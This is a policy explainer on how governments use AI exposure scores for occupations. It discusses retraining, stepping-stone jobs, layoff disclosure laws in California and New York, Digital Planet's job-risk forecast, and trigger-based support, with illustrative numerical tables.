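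An occupation with a high exposure score can still be worth retraining for. Hyman and colleagues estimate that in 25% to 40% of occupations, displaced workers who trained for more exposed work typically earned more than the comparison workers they were matched with. Web developers have an exposure score of 64%, but the government still expects their number to grow. A careers adviser who sent everyone to the least exposed jobs would steer people away from some of the better-paid work and crowd them into the remaining jobs. It makes more sense to ask which tasks AI is taking over in an occupation and whether employers are still hiring beginners for it.

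In research that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers who moved to jobs requiring more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to jobs requiring less skill never caught up.

### The loss of stepping-stone jobs

Many people without a degree reach better-paid work through a job in between. A waiter might become a receptionist, learn how an office runs, and later manage one. The waiter's job is mostly not exposed to AI, but the receptionist's is. The waiter's exposure score therefore leaves out the risk that firms stop hiring receptionists, which would close off this route to better pay even if the waiter kept their current job.

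Suppose that 100 waiters in a town move into office jobs each year and that 30 of them eventually become supervisors or specialists. If AI halves office hiring and nothing else changes, 50 fewer waiters move each year, and 15 fewer eventually become supervisors or specialists. Unemployment figures don't show this loss. The drop in office hiring may also hold down waiters' pay, because restaurants have less need to compete with offices for staff.

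There are signs that hiring for stepping-stone jobs has already weakened, whatever the cause. Among young people without degrees, Dominski and colleagues found most of the losses in office and customer service jobs, which are typical stepping stones. Their data don't show what the people who weren't hired would have gone on to do.

Losing customer service jobs could also affect retraining, because people move into these jobs as well as out of them. Customer service was the most common previous occupation among federal trainees, but 3.2% of trainees also worked in it afterwards, slightly more than became medical assistants. A call centre job can offer someone from a kitchen or warehouse regular hours and some prospect of promotion. If chatbots take over the simpler calls, the people who answer them now will need new jobs, and those who would have replaced them will need another route to better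 work. A course can sometimes provide one, but unlike a call centre job, it rarely pays a wage while the person learns.

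## How should labour policy use exposure scores?

A government can reasonably use exposure scores to choose which occupations to watch, but the scores are a poor basis for deciding who gets help or what kind. Laid-off helpline staff, secretaries with new duties and graduates who can't find a first job may all come from occupations with the same score, but they need different kinds of help.

### Matching the help to the problem

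| What is happening | Evidence that would show it | Help that fits | Help that would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose their jobs | Layoffs and benefit claims by occupation | Income support, wage insurance, job search help | A course in using AI at the old job |
| Tasks change | Surveys of workers, employers' records | Training at work, a say in how employers introduce AI tools | Retraining for another occupation |
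| Firms stop hiring beginners | Hiring by age and occupation | Apprenticeships, subsidies for hiring beginners | Unemployment benefits, which usually require past earnings |
| Pay falls but the jobs remain | Pay of the same workers over time | Collective bargaining, tax measures for low earners | Wage insurance, which pays out only after a job loss |

Misreading exposure scores can lead to policies that harm the workers they are meant to help. Suppose a state takes web developers' very high exposure as a sign of displacement and pays them to train as lorry drivers. Some would leave an occupation that the government expects to grow. If the same state assumes that customer service jobs are only changing, it might train representatives to work with chatbots even though employers need fewer representatives.

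Policies that suit the problem can still have drawbacks. If AI lets more people do a job and pay falls, a union agreement could protect current workers' pay, but employers might then hire fewer of the newcomers who could now do the work. A tax credit for low earners does not discourage hiring in this way, but employers may gain part of the benefit by offering lower wages.

Some proposals allow for several readings of a high exposure score. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, collects endorsements of a bill that would tax large technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. A mixed package makes sense while the evidence is unclear, although each part gets less money than it would alone.

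### What it costs to help everyone with a high score

Manning and Aguirre estimate that only about one in six of the 37.1 million highly exposed US workers are in occupations with low adaptive capacity.

Suppose a government has $10 billion to spend in a year when 3% of highly exposed workers lose their jobs. Both figures are invented.

| Who receives help | People | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
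| All highly exposed workers | 37.1 million | $270 |
| Those in occupations with low adaptive capacity | 6.1 million | $1,640 |
| Highly exposed workers who lose their jobs | 1.1 million | $9,000 |
| Those who lose their jobs and were in low-capacity occupations | 0.18 million | $55,000 |

If everyone with a high score gets an equal share of the money, about $8.4 billion goes to people in occupations outside the low-capacity group. Most of these people will still have their jobs at the end of the year. Paying only people who lose their jobs, as unemployment insurance already does, saves far more than selecting occupations more carefully, and it requires no exposure score.

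The broad group of 37.1 million is a better target for help with changing tasks, since many of them may need to learn new tools whether or not they have savings. But targeting by exposure still leaves out roughly 30 million workers who, by the same index, have low adaptive capacity and work in less exposed occupations.

### How governments use the scores now

California has probably gone furthest in using exposure scores. Its Employment Development Department (EDD) launched a tracker of unemployment claims in occupations with different levels of exposure in July 2026, according to *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*. The department describes the new federal exposure categories as another tool for finding where tasks, and possibly employment, may change.

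The department's use of exposure scores is sound, because it sorts workers by exposure and then looks at what happens to them. Equitable Growth reports that benefit claims rose among some exposed groups, including highly educated workers, but that the tracker's creators say other economic influences could explain the pattern. The tracker also leaves out graduates who never got a job, because they can't claim benefits.

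California has also put nearly $750,000 into an AI strategy for its 45 local workforce boards, which run training and job search services. That is about $17,000 per board, enough for planning but not for retraining many people. An uncertain score is a sensible basis for planning, because little is lost if the score is wrong.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes career profiles with the projected growth of each occupation. A careers adviser should read these alongside the exposure categories, which put customer service and web development together. The adviser should then ask local employers whether they agree with the projections.

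Policy papers often rely on the 2023 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, but Lund and colleagues found that they often leave out the original warnings. The ratings are also less accurate outside the United States. A British study had to convert American occupation codes into British ones and assume that the jobs matched. The count of 6.1 million vulnerable workers also uses the 2023 ratings, so an official who cites it is relying on judgements about early versions of GPT-4.

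The British government's plans mostly don't require an exposure score. In a written answer from September 2026, *Employment* (UK Parliament, 2026), the Department for Work and Pensions said that every adult in the UK is eligible for free AI training, with the aim of reaching 10 million workers by 2030. It is also developing apprenticeships and job placements for young people, and has set up an AI Economics Institute to study AI's effects on the economy. Universal training avoids the risk of targeting the wrong occupations, but it mainly suits people whose tasks are changing. The answer lists no new income support for people who lose their jobs.

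### Making employers report job cuts

Several American states want employers to say when AI is behind a layoff. In 2025, New York began asking about this on the notices that firms must file before large layoffs. A year later, no employer had cited AI, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

Employers do cite AI elsewhere as a reason for job cuts. Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas attributed to AI 21% of the job cuts announced in the United States in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 142,393 cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

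A company that tells investors it is replacing staff with AI may look efficient. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* notes that shares in the financial technology firm Block rose by about 20% after it announced AI-related cuts of roughly 40% of its workforce. Giving a state labour department the same explanation brings a company no benefit and may attract attention. Company announcements may therefore overstate AI's role in layoffs and official notices may understate it, so neither is a good measure of displacement.

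California's new law requires more detail. It applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer must report the number of people affected, their occupations and locations, the job functions it will automate and the type of AI system. The state will publish quarterly summaries. The text does not set the July 2027 start date that Giella gives, and most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them.

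The law covers workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and a mass layoff means at least 50 people within 30 days. An insurer that replaces 40 claims handlers in January and another 40 in March would not have to report either cut.

It also leaves out reduced hiring, which economists have so far found to be the main reason young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen. Earlier versions, listed in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have made employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. A California State Assembly committee analysis still included that duty, but legislators removed it before the final vote. The law instead requires the EDD to report on AI and hiring by January 2028, and the report may cover hiring trends by level of AI exposure.

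Even the notice requirement that legislators dropped would not have covered many hiring cuts. A firm that cut its yearly intake of junior analysts from 30 to 20 would not have had to give notice, because it would not have permanently stopped hiring them.

A New York bill comes closer to covering this. It would require private employers with more than 50 staff to report each year on how AI affects their workforce, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The reports would cover layoffs, reduced hours, new hires and posts left unfilled because of AI, according to a Taiwanese business report, 林's *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* (2026). Firms that failed to report would have 90 days to comply, after which they could face fines of up to $500 a day. Both houses passed the bill in June 2026, but in late August its sponsors were still asking the governor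 to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their layoff notices whether AI or other new technology played a part. In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would also require disclosure in mass layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

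All these rules rely on employers to name a cause, which may be hard even for honest ones. If sales fall by 10% and AI saves 10% of working time in the same year, a manager who lays off 15% of the staff can't easily say how many of those layoffs AI caused. Facts that don't depend on naming a cause, such as how many people a firm hired for each occupation, would be easier to check.

### Forecasting job losses town by town

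Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, tries to estimate job losses from records of AI use. It estimates that 9.3 million US jobs are at risk over the next two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Its American AI Jobs Risk Index covers 784 occupations and 530 local areas, so that officials can direct help to particular places. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, has the highest risk, at 9.9% of jobs, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*.

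The calculation depends heavily on assumptions set out in Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology*. The researchers use records from Claude and Copilot to estimate which tasks people automate most. The records give only relative amounts, so the researchers assume that AI already automates 25% of the most affected tasks and scale the others to match.

They then assume that automation of every task follows the same S-shaped curve. If p is the share of a task that AI automates, moving t units along the curve gives

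new p ÷ (1 − new p) = e^t × old p ÷ (1 − old p).

Digital Planet sets t at 5. The middle column below shows what a value of 3 would give.

| Share automated now | After 3 units | After 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 60% |
| 10% | 69% | 94% |
| 25% | 87% | 98% |

The choice matters most for tasks that AI hardly does today. The methodology includes no way to convert units to years, so the headline's "two to five years" is a judgement, not a result of the calculation.

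The researchers get from tasks to jobs by applying a relationship that Autor and Thompson estimated from American employment between 1980 and 2018. A response that took nearly four decades may not happen within five years. The index also leaves out new jobs because the researchers think the evidence on them is too thin. The 9.3 million figure is best read as one scenario for gross job losses, and the sevenfold range better reflects current knowledge.

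Digital Planet calculates a place's exposure score by weighting national occupation scores by local employment, so two towns with the same mix of jobs get the same score even if employers in only one of them use AI. A local board can use these scores to see whether its area has an unusually large number of programmers or claims handlers, but not whether those workers are struggling.

Directing money to the places with the highest risk would favour San Jose, Washington and Boston, where displaced workers are more likely to have savings and other employers nearby. AEI, a Washington think tank, calls for closely monitoring how displaced coders and technical writers find new work. It also calls for AI training outside metropolitan areas, where people risk falling behind.

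The Fletcher School recommends wage insurance, unemployment insurance that covers gig and contract workers, and company disclosure of AI's effects on staff. This advice is easier to defend than the forecast, because the measures could be worthwhile whether AI displaces 2 million people or 20 million.

### Triggers instead of forecasts

Equitable Growth calls exposure scores "conjecture", arguing that nobody can yet check them against what AI eventually does to each occupation. But it accepts that, until better data exist, the scores can inform decisions about where to direct support. Yin is firmer in the IZA World of Labor piece, saying that governments shouldn't base retraining priorities on a single model's estimate.

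The ILO says that governments should treat exposure as an early warning that tasks may change, not as a forecast of job losses. It wants them to read the scores alongside data on employment, pay, job moves and AI adoption. As an example of a job loss that task ratings would miss, it cites typewriter mechanics, who lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters, not because a machine could repair them. A low-scoring occupation can disappear in the same way if AI removes the need for what it provides.

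Lund and colleagues propose that governments prepare for several possible futures and decide beforehand what would trigger each response. For example, a government would state what it will do if secretaries' benefit claims rise by a given amount, so it wouldn't have to predict how many secretaries will lose their jobs by 2030.

The main objection is that help may then arrive too late. A former White House technology official who supports Kelly's bill recalls that internet policy arrived years after the damage. New training places take time to create, and in Levy Yeyati's model some displaced workers leave the labour force permanently while they wait.

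A badly chosen trigger makes the delay worse. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The national rate was 4.2% in June 2026. From that level, if all 6.1 million exposed workers in low-capacity occupations lost their jobs, the rate would rise to only about 7.8% in a labour force of about 170 million, too low to trigger the extension. Wyden's bill would also set minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of workers, and those changes wouldn't have to wait for unemployment to rise.

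Triggers for single occupations would react sooner but raise more false alarms. Suppose officials test each occupation every quarter, and 5% of unchanged occupations look worse by chance. Among the 831 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics rates, that means about 42 false alarms a quarter. Watching only the 206 in the top exposure category would reduce that to about 10, and also waiting for a second bad quarter would reduce it to fewer than one, provided the errors are independent. A recession would break that condition by hitting many occupations at once, so officials would also need to compare each occupation with similar but less exposed ones.

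### Where to look, when to act and whom to help first

The objection about delay is much weaker if governments require less evidence for some measures than for others. Based on exposure scores, officials can start preparations that cost little but take time, such as writing the rules for wage insurance or arranging spare college places. Paying benefits or subsidies to large numbers of people costs much more, and can wait for evidence that workers are being hurt, as long as the law already sets out who will qualify.

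A local workforce board could start with occupations that rank high on several scores, then check hiring, unemployment claims and pay, and then consider how well the affected workers could cope. The outcomes in the example below are invented, but the adaptive capacity ratings for testers and secretaries follow Manning and Aguirre's index.

| Occupation | Exposure | Outcomes in the area | Adaptive capacity | What the board does |
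|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software testers | High | Claims rise for two quarters | High | Offers job search help |
| Secretaries | High | Claims rise for two quarters | Low | Offers job search help, income support and paid training, and contacts them first |
| Paralegals | High | Employment steady, new AI tools | Not needed yet | Helps employers train staff |
| Junior accountants | High | Few layoffs, hiring halves | Little use for people not yet hired | Pays for apprenticeships |
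| Roofers | Low | No change | Not needed yet | Checks again next year |

If roofers' claims rise sharply, the board should help them too, whatever their score. The adaptive capacity index describes occupations, not individuals, so it is also only a guide to whom to contact first. Once a person asks for help, a caseworker can ask about their savings, skills and family circumstances.

The board should also ask workers what has changed, as Lund and colleagues recommend, because workers will often notice changes before they appear in official data. A group of paralegals might report that a new tool has taken over document review and that their firm has stopped replacing people who leave. The board would then have reason to look at hiring as well as training.

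### The data officials still lack

Most of the evidence in the board's table is hard to get for a single town. American employers already report wages to their states, but these records generally don't include workers' occupations. At a Senate hearing in July 2026 that Roll Call covered, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked Congress to add occupations to the records so that officials could see which jobs are growing or shrinking. A board could then spot a fall in the hiring of secretaries without needing employers to attribute it to AI.

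Palagashvili also wanted to link firms' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and pay. That would let economists compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, instead of inferring AI's effects from an occupation's score. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for common definitions. If one survey counts any use of a chatbot as adoption and another counts only paid software, their results can't be combined.

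The PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys and have the Labor Department track how workers move between affected jobs. Firms would share data on their use of AI only voluntarily, so those cutting jobs might be the least likely to take part.

At the hearing, Palagashvili also asked for a timely count of people starting one-person businesses, which better occupational records wouldn't provide. Without that count, officials may struggle to tell whether a designer who has left a company's payroll is out of work or has used AI to start a business alone.
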